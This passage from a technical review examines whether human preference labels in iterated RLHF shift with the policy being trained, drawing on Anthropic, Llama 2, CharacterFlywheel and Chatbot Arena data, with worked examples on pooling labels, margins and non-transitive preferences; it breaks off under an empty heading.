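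The two results conflict less than they seem to. A one-point change, from "slightly better" to "about the same", would have counted as a failure in the memory study. People judging similarity also do not have to decide whether detail matters more than brevity, and preferences are most likely to change when people have to make that kind of decision.

Annotators also tend to disagree more when the responses are more alike. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 20 graduate-level annotators compare answers to 50 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. The two judgements conflicted for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and for 33.2% when both came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Different people judged each order, so these figures measure disagreement between people, not how consistent each person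 is. RLHF pairs also usually come from a single model. If later policy versions produce answers that are harder to tell apart, the change in samples will lower agreement even if nobody's standard has changed.

Low agreement can come from chance alone, so it isn't by itself evidence of policy dependence. Suppose an annotator has an 80% chance of choosing the long basil answer every time they see the pair. They will choose it twice 64% of the time and the short one twice 4% of the time, so their two labels will match 68% of the time. This is the same rate as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, even though the annotator's standard hasn't changed. The table compares this annotator with two others.

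| Annotator | Chance of choosing the long answer, first time | Second time | Labels match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Fixed standard, more noise | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| Changed standard | 80% | 60% | 56% |

The last two annotators repeat their labels equally often, but only one has changed standard. That annotator's rate of choosing the long answer falls from 80% to 60%, while the other's stays at 67%. The labels are policy-dependent only if this rate changes with the model whose outputs the annotator has been reading. A controlled relabelling experiment would check whether the rate differs between annotators who have been reading different models at the same time.

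### Practice, fatigue and working conditions

Even a steady shift in the choice rate may come from annotators getting better with practice rather than from a change in the model. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), which asked people whether sources supported a model's statements, found that the quality of their work on summaries rose as they absorbed the guidelines. An annotator who learns to check facts more carefully could start to notice the bad advice about the cold windowsill and switch to the short basil answer. The reversal described earlier as a changed standard could therefore happen even if the model had never improved.

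Revised instructions can have a similar effect. In a smaller experiment, Zouhar and colleagues kept the translation systems the same but gave translators clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a scale with a description of each level. The average number of errors they marked per passage rose from 2.8 to 3.5, and the average gap between two translators' scores fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. Someone who saw only the error counts might have concluded that the translations had got worse.

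Developers may also revise the instructions in response to the current model's outputs, as the practitioners in the criteria-drift study did with their own rules. The model would then affect the labels through the instructions, even if every annotator followed them faithfully.

Fatigue would probably make labels noisier, or make people fall back on a default such as choosing the longer answer. Fatigue could also increase as the model improves. Feng and colleagues' annotators took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare two answers from the same model, against 7.3 minutes for answers from models of different ability. If a better model produces pairs that are harder to tell apart, each pair will take more work and annotators may tire sooner.

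Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could change which responses annotators prefer. Workers might, for example, alternate between labelling distressing material and comparing ordinary responses, and carry the strain from one task into the other. They write the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ as

P = σ(r(x, y₁ | s) − r(x, y₂ | s))

where *s* is the annotator's state, including their mood and attention. If states vary randomly around a normal level, their effects tend to average out over many labels. If annotators are under strain for months and it pushes their choices in one direction, collecting more labels will not remove the bias. Checking whether annotators agree with each other will not reveal it either if they all work under the same conditions.

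Replacing *s* with the current policy π would turn this into a formula for a policy-dependent label. If a new checkpoint arrived just as the workload increased, the effects of the model and of stress would be hard to separate. Researchers would need to compare annotators who work under the same conditions but read outputs from different models. The stress hypothesis is also untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five predictions and a plan for a pilot study but no data, and most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing responses.

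## What do the records of successive labelling rounds show?

Developers who train a model in rounds collect labels on successive versions, so their records could show signs of a change in annotators' standards. Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 published unusually detailed accounts of this process. At Anthropic, annotators' choices became harder to predict as the model improved, and at Meta, annotators expressed weaker preferences. Both could happen whether or not the annotators' standards changed.

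### Anthropic's iterated online RLHF

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. At first the replies came from a single model with 52 billion parameters and no RLHF training. The researchers then had it write several candidates for each reply, usually 16, and used an early reward model to pick the best one to show. Finally, they trained a series of models with RLHF and gave the crowdworkers new ones roughly every week for about five weeks, a procedure they call iterated online RLHF. In each round they added the new labels to the old ones and trained a new reward model and policy on the combined data.

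They tested their final reward model on labels from each source. Its accuracy is how often it gave the higher score to the reply the crowdworker had chosen.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons collected | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several candidates | 52,000 | 70% |
| Weekly RLHF models | 22,000 | 67% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that good replies are harder to tell apart. They separately tested reward models only on pairs where both replies scored highly, and accuracy fell as they raised the minimum score. They suggest three reasons, none of which involves a change in what crowdworkers want: differences between sophisticated replies are subtler, the training data contains few excellent replies, and two excellent replies tend to have similar scores.

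Under the Bradley–Terry model, if every pair had the same score gap and the reward model were perfectly calibrated, 74% accuracy would imply a gap of 1.05 and 67% a gap of 0.71. The replies' scores would therefore have to be only a third closer to explain the drop. But a changed standard could produce the same figure. If the gaps stayed at 1.05, but crowdworkers reversed their usual preference on one in seven of the newest pairs and the reward model didn't learn the change, its accuracy would be 74% on six-sevenths of the pairs and 26% on the rest, which averages 67%.

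Bai and colleagues themselves suggest that the crowdworkers' standard may have changed, though they do so to explain a different result. They compared models using Elo scores, which turn win rates into ratings as in chess, and found that models without RLHF training scored closer together than in an earlier study. They attribute this mainly to a change in how they sampled replies, but add that "changes in crowdworker expectations" may have contributed, since the crowdworkers had mostly been talking to better models. They did not test this explanation, and they mention turnover among the crowdworkers as another possible cause. Changed expectations would fit the gain-and-loss curve from prospect theory, on which two replies far below the standard look nearly alike.

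That turnover also makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues expect that the quality of their crowdworkers improved during the project. The researchers discouraged repetition, so people who had done the task many times may have moved on to more esoteric requests. They also left out every comparison given the weakest grade of preference. If near-ties became more common as the model improved, most of them would be missing from the data.

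The researchers also trained two policies on equal amounts of data, one using only labels on the initial model's outputs and the other using an even mixture from all three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy, so the later data was useful. But if standards had shifted, these crowdworkers would have held the newer standard, which would also have favoured the policy trained partly on newer labels.

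### Fourteen weeks of Llama 2

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, received responses from two variants of the model and had to choose one. They then rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure", which served as a tie. Over the 14 weeks, the share of "negligibly better" ratings rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this shift to better models, which left annotators choosing between two equally good responses.

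Their other results make this plausible. Reward scores suggest that the worst responses gradually disappeared from the model's output, and annotators can easily choose "significantly better" when one response in a pair is terrible. RLHF also made the model's answers to factual prompts more uniform, even at settings meant to increase variety.

But the grades alone cannot confirm the explanation. In an invented example, response quality is spread evenly over a range, and annotators grade each pair by the difference in quality.

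| | Early round | Later round, closer responses | Later round, stricter grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of quality | 0 to 10 | 6 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Gap needed for "significantly better" | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Largest gap for "negligibly better" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Share "significantly better" | 49% | 6% | 6% |
| Share "negligibly better" | 10% | 23% | 23% |

The two later rounds have identical grades, although only the responses changed in one and only the annotators in the other.

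Closer responses are still the more likely explanation, because annotators would have to become 2.5 times as demanding to have the same effect. Annotators might even be expected to become less demanding, since people who see many close pairs could get used to small differences and start calling a moderate gap "significantly better". If they had graded each pair only against other recent pairs, each grade's share would have stayed about the same. The fall in the top grade's share suggests that they kept, at least in part, a stable idea of what a large difference is.

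Touvron and colleagues also report the reward models' accuracy for each grade of preference strength. They trained one model for helpfulness and one for safety, and used the grades in training to push the two responses' scores further apart when the preference was stronger.

| Reward model, tested on labels of its own kind | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
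|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

Both models did little better than guessing on the weakest grade, and annotators agreed with each other less on similar responses. A change in the mix of grades alone can therefore lower a reward model's overall accuracy. With equal shares of the four grades, the helpfulness model would be right 66% of the time. With shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from the strongest grade to the weakest, that would fall to 62%. The published accuracies pool test examples from every batch, so they cannot show whether labels of the same grade became harder to predict.

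Much else changed over the 14 weeks.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 7 | Batch 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5,561 | 84,388 | 249,356 |
| Tokens per response | 159 | 210 | 259 |
| Tokens per example, including the conversation | 547 | 662 | 1,008 |
| Turns per conversation | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

Meta kept adding annotators, and the existing ones became faster. It told them to begin with simple prompts and move on to complex ones. After each update, it drew responses from both the new model and the previous one. Harder prompts could make annotators less sure of their choice, longer conversations could make the difference between two responses harder to notice, and new recruits might avoid the extreme grade. With the raw data, a statistician could adjust for length and compare each annotator's labels over time. But even then it would be hard to separate the effect of the model's improvement from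 the effect of the annotators' experience, because both increased over the same weeks.

The safety annotators also recorded whether each response was safe, which is closer to a single-response rating. Both responses were safe in 47% of pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. These totals cover the whole project, so they do not show whether annotators became stricter about what counts as safe.

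### Newer reports

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account. It covers the development of 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In late 2024, the developers trained four reward models in succession, each on all the labels gathered so far, and tested them on four batches. The accuracies below are for annotators' comparisons of replies to existing conversations.

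| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did much worse on later batches than on those it had trained on. When annotators chatted with the characters live, accuracy on later batches was only 50–55%. Rapid changes in annotators' standards could explain this, but so could new topics and new kinds of reply.

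Training the reward models on new labels did little or no harm to their accuracy on old ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines consistent. If the new labels had contradicted the old ones on similar pairs, accuracy on the old labels should have dropped, so the result is weak evidence against a large change of standard. It is weak because the reward models had 70 billion parameters, and the topics and style of a pair may reveal which round it came from. A reward model could therefore fit a different standard for each round without losing accuracy on the old labels.

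Noise could also hide a modest change. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people label each pair. Training raised accuracy on labels from one randomly chosen annotator only slightly, from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%.

The guidelines also changed somewhat. When the model began to overuse emojis, Nie and colleagues adjusted the guidelines and the data mix to correct it, so the model's habits affected later labels through the instructions. Annotators also had to say whether each reply was "templated", meaning that it repeated a pattern or phrase found across many replies. By definition, that judgment depends on the current model. A reply that opens with "OMG" is templated only if the model says it constantly. The question concerns single replies, but an annotator who has just marked a reply as templated may well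 count that against it when ranking the pair.

The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on ByteDance's model for images and text, says that the developers used their latest reward models to rank responses in advance, as guidance for the human annotators. An annotator who defers to the suggested ranking may give a different label in a later round because the reward model has changed, even if their own standard is the same.

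Public data is too limited to settle the matter. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He also expects developers to throw away more of their early batches, which a comparison over time would need, because of quality problems. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that widely used datasets lack repeated items or information about timing, and that the same person rarely rates the same output twice. There seems to be no public dataset in which annotators labelled the same pairs before and after a model update.

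### Votes on models that did not change

Chatbot Arena's records avoid one of these problems because some of its models stayed the same for months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* covers 1.26 million votes on pairs of such models between May 2023 and August 2024. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise was nearly as large after the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, which suggests that harder questions explain little of it. New voters don't seem to explain it either, because the rise was 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared each voter's later votes with their earlier ones, although they could identify voters only by network address. Voters who joined later were also harsher on their first recorded vote.

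Relative judgements were much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share had a trend of 0.00 points a month in 2024, with a standard error of 0.13. This share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes and few models. Ties showed no trend. This would happen if voters became stricter about both responses and the stricter standard cancelled out in the comparison. But the share pools many pairs, so reversals in opposite directions could also cancel out, for example if some voters moved towards accuracy and others towards brevity.

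A moving standard could explain part of the shift to weaker grades in Llama 2's data, despite the flat trend in ties, because Meta's annotators had no "both are bad" option. Someone who disliked both responses still had to choose a grade and might have settled on "negligibly better / unsure". If the annotators had become pickier as fast as Arena's voters, this could have added five or six percentage points to that grade over 14 weeks. That probably wouldn't account for the whole change, which Touvron and colleagues call dramatic.

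Arena's data also doesn't record which other AI systems voters had been using, so it cannot show that better models raised voters' standards. The platform chose which models each voter saw, and seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters judge the next one more harshly. This is evidence against an immediate contrast effect, but it does not rule out a slow change over months.

### Relabelling archived pairs

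*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* proposes testing for a slow change by giving people stronger or weaker AI to use and then having them all rate the same saved pairs. A developer could do this with preference labels, using several hundred pairs from its archive, each with two finished answers to a one-off question, so that no label depends on who will continue the text. Some pairs should have a clear winner, and others should set one criterion against another, such as accuracy against brevity.

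All the annotators would first label half of these pairs under the same instructions. The developer would then randomly assign each annotator to work with either an older or a newer model for several weeks, without telling them which. Both groups would get the same prompts and work the same hours. Towards the end, the developer would mix the other half of the archived pairs into the annotators' normal work. For each pair, annotators would choose a response or call a tie, rate how strong their preference is, and say whether each response is acceptable on its own.

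The table compares the group that worked with the newer, better model with the group that worked with the older one.

| What annotators record | Fixed standard | Shared moving standard | Standards that move by criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of response | No difference | Same favourite, though it may win more or less often | Reversals on some pairs that trade one criterion against another |
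| Ties | No difference | No difference if annotators simply subtract the standard; otherwise more or fewer | More on some pairs, fewer on others |
| Strength grades | No difference | Same as for ties | Stronger on some pairs, weaker or reversed on others |
| Ratings of single responses | No difference | Lower for both responses | Lower or higher, depending on the response's strengths and weaknesses |

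Random assignment controls for most of the explanations that the historical records cannot rule out, because both groups gain practice and hear the same news about AI. The newer model may still produce more closely matched pairs of responses, which are more tiring to compare. Swapping the groups between models halfway through would help to check for this. If annotators' standards depend on the current model, each group's labels should then move towards those the other group gave before the swap. Skills gained through practice should remain after the swap.

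The direction of any reversals would show which mechanism caused them. Loss-averse annotators would favour the response that shares the current model's trade-off, while annotators who watch for the model's usual faults would favour the other one. The researchers should predict the direction for each pair in advance, because opposite reversals could cancel in an average. They should also analyse grades and choices separately, because if annotators get used to close pairs and start calling moderate gaps large, their grades will become stronger without any change in which response they prefer.

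A single reversed label would be weak evidence, because people often change their minds anyway. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs labelled "much better", because people repeated their weaker preferences inconsistently. A relabelling experiment should keep the close pairs, since a small change of standard is most likely to reverse those. If about half of annotators choose each response, the experiment would need roughly 1,600 labels per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between the groups. It would need more in practice, because labels from the same person or on the same pair are not independent. Even ten times that number would be a small fraction of the comparisons in Llama 2's final weekly batch.

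A cheaper option is to include the same few hundred pairs in every weekly batch. This would show whether the labels for those pairs change over time, but not whether any change came from the model's influence, the labellers' practice or something else.

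## What does a reward model learn from labels pooled across policy versions?

Developers rarely relabel old pairs. When a new policy version arrives, they often add its labels to the earlier ones and train the next reward model on the whole pool. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the usual loss selects the scores whose predicted choice rates come closest to the rates in the data, with each pair weighted in proportion to how often annotators compared it. A new policy version can therefore affect the result by changing how often each pair appears, the choice rates, or both.

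### One standard, new samples

If annotators keep the same standard and one set of scores explains all their choices, every round of labels is evidence about those scores, however often each pair appears. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) assumes in its theory of repeated labelling that the labels in every round come from one Bradley–Terry model. Its algorithm learns from all the rounds so far, and the main difficulty is then to choose policies that produce informative pairs.

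Later rounds help because they cover responses that earlier ones missed. Suppose the spring labels put the short basil answer 3 points above the vague one, and the autumn labels put the complete answer 3 points above the short one. Because both rounds include the short answer, together they put the complete answer 6 points above the vague one, although nobody compared those two.

Pukdee and colleagues measure this kind of coverage with a quantity they call connectivity. It is low when two quite different scoring functions can agree on nearly all the pairs annotators compared but disagree about the responses that matter at test time. To see whether connectivity helps explain accuracy, they trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general requests from one of the four, UltraFeedback.

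| Training data | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with many safety comparisons had the lowest connectivity and performed worst. Connectivity was only loosely related to performance, since UltraFeedback performed best without having the highest connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's result to the larger gaps between its scores, which make it easier to rank two responses correctly. Four datasets and one test set are not much evidence, but the result fits the common practice of collecting labels on each new policy version.

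### Two standards in one pool

If the standard changes, the pool contains different choice rates for the same pair. Let *w* be the share of the pair's labels that come from the earlier round, and let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which annotators choose response A in the two rounds. A reward model that fits the pair exactly learns

pooled rate = w · p₁ + (1 − w) · p₂

lead of A = log(pooled rate / (1 − pooled rate))

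The loss-averse annotator chose the accurate, wordy response A over the brief, careless response B 88% of the time under one model and 12% of the time under another. These rates correspond to leads of 2 and −2 for A.

| Labels from the earlier round | Pooled rate for A | Learned lead of A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 2 |
| 80% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 27% | −0.99 |
| 0% | 12% | −2 |

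With equal shares, the reward model scores A and B equally, although the annotator had a strong preference in both rounds. With an 80–20 split, it learns a lead of 0.99, which the annotator held in neither round. This differs from the weighted average of the two leads, 1.2, because pooling averages the choice rates rather than the scores.

More labels make the estimate more precise but don't move it closer to either standard. With labels drawn at random from the equal pool, the standard error of the learned lead falls from about 0.2 with 100 labels to 0.02 with 10,000, but the estimate still centres on zero.

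The shares depend on how many labels developers buy in each round. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a score fitted to many people's comparisons reflects how the comparisons were sampled and is not a neutral summary of human preference. Llama 2's batches grew so quickly that the first seven of the 14 contain only 20% of the comparisons, while the last contains 18%. If annotators had changed their standard after the seventh batch, the new standard would have dominated the pool, but if they had changed it just before the last batch, the old one would have, even though the next policy would be descended from the newest model. Developers can weight labels unequally, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) treats how to combine data across rounds as a design choice.

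A much smaller change can also affect the policy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a case in which a fifth of the labels come from annotators under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than the others to choose a certain response. The pooled rate moves from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the response's lead. With the penalty weight of 0.4 used for the basil answers, the trained policy's odds of writing that response rise by a factor of 1.35. The same arithmetic applies if a new policy version causes the shift, and the effect would add up if the shift always favoured the same feature, such as brevity.

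Developers also cannot recover the separate rates from the pooled rate. If annotators choose A 75% of the time overall, A may have had a lead of 1.1 in both rounds. Or annotators may have chosen A almost every time in one round, with a lead of 10, and half the time in the other, with a lead of zero, for an average lead of 5. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove a general version of this for two annotators with different scores. Even with unlimited labels, any algorithm that uses only the pooled choices can produce estimates arbitrarily far from the annotators' average scores.

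Choice rates for more responses contain more information. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on mixtures, in which each choice comes from one of several sets of scores. If there are two sets, and every pair among at least five responses is compared, the choice rates almost always determine both. RLHF data rarely comes close to this, because annotators usually compare each response only once. It helps that developers know which round each label came from, but they can compare the two rounds' standards directly only if annotators labelled some of the same pairs in both.

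The reward model's fit may not reveal the problem. For a single pair of responses, some difference in scores will match any pooled choice rate between 0 and 1, so an even split between two strong, opposing preferences looks the same as a pair that everyone finds hard to judge. With three or more responses, the pooled rates may not fit any set of scores. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choice rates that no set of scores could fit exactly. As they increased the data from 128 comparisons to 131,072, the reward model's scores converged on the best available fit, and the error in those scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. But the average error in its predicted choice rates fell only from 10.2 percentage points to 6.6. When a set of scores could explain the choices, that error fell from 6.9 points to 2.8.

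### Rounds with no pairs in common

The conflict usually stays hidden because each round labels different pairs. Suppose an early and a late policy version each produce one wordy, accurate answer and one brief, careless answer to the same prompt. In the first round, annotators compare the two early answers and choose the wordy one 88% of the time. In the second, they compare the two late answers and choose the brief one 88% of the time. Their standard may have reversed, but infinitely many sets of scores for the four answers would each fit the labels from both rounds.

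| Possible fit | Early wordy | Early brief | Late wordy | Late brief | Chance that early wordy beats late wordy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds overlap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Late answers score higher | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 5% |
| Early answers score higher | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 99.9% |

All three fits have the same loss because each scores the early wordy answer and the late brief answer 2 higher than the other answer from the same round. Adding any constant to both late scores leaves the loss unchanged. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) states the general rule that if no comparisons connect two sets of objects, there is no basis for ranking one set against the other.

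A reward model still has to score all four answers, and it does so by generalising from their features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that a reward model's scores outside the labelled data are learned rather than observed. Suppose the network treats wordiness as a single feature with a fixed value. Annotators rewarded wordiness in one round and penalised it equally in the other, so with equal numbers of labels the network learns a value of zero. This is the same average as for a repeated pair, although no pair was repeated.

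If the late answers have headings, for example, a more flexible network might learn to reward wordiness only in answers without them. It would then fit both rounds well. But its score for a new wordy answer would depend on whether that answer resembled the early policy's writing or the late policy's, and that resemblance doesn't indicate which standard the developers wanted.

One comparison across the rounds would determine the ranking of all four answers. If annotators choose the late wordy answer over the early wordy one 73% of the time, the late answer scores 1 point higher, and the four scores are 0 for early brief, 2 for early wordy, 3 for late wordy and 5 for late brief. We still couldn't tell from these scores whether the annotators' standard had changed, because four scores have three independent differences and can match any three choice rates that link the answers in a chain.

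A second comparison across the rounds could expose it. The scores predict that the late brief answer will beat the early brief one 99% of the time. If annotators choose it only 73% of the time, no set of scores can match all four rates. This would show that something is wrong with the single-score assumption, but not that the current policy caused it, because Xing's uneven attention could also produce such rates.

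Developers create such links when they sample from several checkpoints at once, as Meta did after each update to Llama 2. Bai and colleagues used several snapshots at the same time, from different points in RL training and from different online iterations. A label links two snapshots directly only if each produced one of the replies in the pair. Even when both replies come from the same snapshot, annotators still judge older and newer models' replies during the same weeks, which helps to separate differences between the replies from changes in the annotators over time.

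Comparing the first and last versions through a chain of neighbouring versions is less reliable than comparing them directly. If each link has an independent error of 0.1, four links have a combined error of 0.2. If the annotators' standard shifts the estimate by 0.1 in the same direction at each link, the shifts add up to 0.4 over four links. Comparing responses from different versions also brings back the problem of annotators holding a model they recognise to its own standard.

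New prompts also make it harder to relate answers across rounds. RLHF labels compare two answers to the same prompt, so no label directly links answers to this week's prompts with answers to last week's, even if the same checkpoint wrote them. The reward model has to generalise from similarities between the prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes letting annotators compare answers to different prompts, because the differences in quality would be larger and the labels more reliable. Such comparisons would also link the rounds, although annotators may find it odd to compare answers on unrelated topics.

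### How strength grades affect the reward scale

If developers train on strength grades, a moving standard can affect the reward model even when it cancels out of the choices. Touvron and colleagues used the grades in training Llama 2's reward models, by adding a margin *m* to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

The margin is larger for stronger preferences. If *m* is 3, the chosen response must score 3 points higher than the rejected one to bring the loss down to 0.69, the loss for a tie without a margin. Touvron and colleagues tested a small set of margins, from 0 for "negligibly better" to 1 for "significantly better", and a large set, from 0 to 3. Here is the helpfulness model's accuracy for each grade:

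| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margins improved accuracy modestly, but they also pushed scores towards the extremes, splitting responses into a high group and a low group. Larger margins increased this effect. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the score distribution and suggest more work on calibrating rewards.

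The loss makes the learned lead depend on the grade as well as the choice rate. Suppose annotators choose the better of two responses 73% of the time under every policy version, and always give the pair the same grade, whichever response they choose. Minimising the loss with the large margins gives these leads:

| Grade | Margin | Learned lead |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 1.00 |
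| Slightly better | 1 | 1.65 |
| Better | 2 | 2.56 |
| Significantly better | 3 | 3.54 |

If annotators become stricter and start to call the same difference "slightly better" when they used to call it "significantly better", the learned lead falls from 3.54 to 1.65, even though they still choose the same response just as often. Pooling the rounds would then make differences between early responses look larger than equal differences between late ones. With a penalty weight of 0.4, a lead of 3.54 multiplies the policy's odds by about 7,000, compared with about 60 for a lead of 1.65, so the policy would train much harder on features that happened to vary in the early rounds.

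Llama 2's preference grades became weaker over the 14 weeks. The responses had probably become closer in quality, which would make smaller margins appropriate. But if part of the change came from the annotators, the margin loss built that part into the reward scale.

### When one score per response is not enough

Even with a fixed standard, a reward model can change as the policy changes if no single set of scores explains the choices. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people and three responses. One person ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The table shows the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these choices when a policy writes the responses with different frequencies.

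| Frequency of A, B and C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | B, C, A |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 | C, A, B |

When the policy mostly writes C, responses A and B are both compared mostly with C, so B does well because it beats C and A does badly because it loses to C. The reward model then predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although two out of three people prefer A. People's preferences are the same in every row and only the samples change, but the pooled rounds no longer all estimate the same target.

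Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores depend on the policy whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent the preferences. Their proof uses the fact that these scores give each response the correct average win rate against the policy's output. The scores can get individual pairs wrong as long as the errors average out. If they are wrong about the pair A and B and the policy starts writing B more often, that error gets more weight in A's average. The errors no longer cancel, so the best-fitting scores have to change.

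Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the chance that a person prefers one to the other. For A and B, that chance is two-thirds, however often the policy writes C. With unlimited data and a network that can represent every choice rate, the sampling policy doesn't affect the model's predictions, provided that each pair appears in the data. They therefore expect that developers could keep a preference model from one round to the next and extend it with new labels, whereas they would have to relearn a reward model. They acknowledge that with limited data or an imperfect network, a preference model will also depend on which pairs it was trained on.

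Their result assumes that the choice rate for a pair depends only on the prompt and the two responses, which no longer holds if the annotators' standard changes. Suppose annotators choose A over B 88% of the time in one round and 12% in the next. A preference model that is given only the texts will learn a rate of 50% if each round supplies half the labels, and 73% if the first round supplies 80% of them. Like a reward model, it averages over the two standards. It would need the policy version, or a proxy for it, as an input to distinguish the two rates.

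### New options and near-duplicates

A new kind of response can also reverse how a reward model ranks two old ones. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* by Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), five people choose between colours. Three prefer blue to red and two prefer red, so blue gets the higher reward. When green is added, the first three rank the colours blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. If annotators compare every pair equally often, standard reward fitting ranks the options by their average win rate, as the Borda count does in voting, which now puts red above blue.

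| Colour | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red now comes first, although the same three people still prefer blue to red. A policy version that introduces a new style of answer could likewise reverse the ranking of two older styles, even if annotators' preferences stay the same. A developer who sees this reversal after a round of labelling might wrongly conclude that the annotators had changed their minds.

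Adding a duplicate response can also change the ranking. In the example from Munos and colleagues, adding an exact copy of C and sampling all four responses equally often has the same effect as writing C half the time, so A falls below B. Procaccia and colleagues call near-identical responses approximate clones, and prove that the standard method, with a penalty on large scores, is not robust to them. Adding one can change the fitted rewards considerably, even when the choice rates are known exactly.

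They illustrate the problem with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave descriptions of romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-duplicates and retrained it, descriptions of art scored highest. The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is. Repeated rounds of RLHF create conditions that favour it, because training makes a policy's answers more alike and later rounds can be much larger than early ones.

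Their remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Two near-duplicates share the weight that one would have had alone, and in the Paris example, adding duplicates left the average scores roughly unchanged. The weights correct for an uneven sample of responses but don't account for when annotators made their choices, so labels that follow two different standards would still be averaged.

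## Which training methods allow for changing labels?

Most methods for repeated rounds of RLHF let the samples change but assume a fixed standard for labelling them. In the online procedure in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a "preference oracle", an idealised annotator, labels pairs from each new policy. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) also accounts for how adjusting the reward changes the next policy and therefore the next pairs. In both procedures the oracle judges only the prompt and the two responses, so a new policy cannot change the label for an old pair. Fewer methods let that label change, and they usually tie the change to the date instead of the policy.

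### Which rounds to keep

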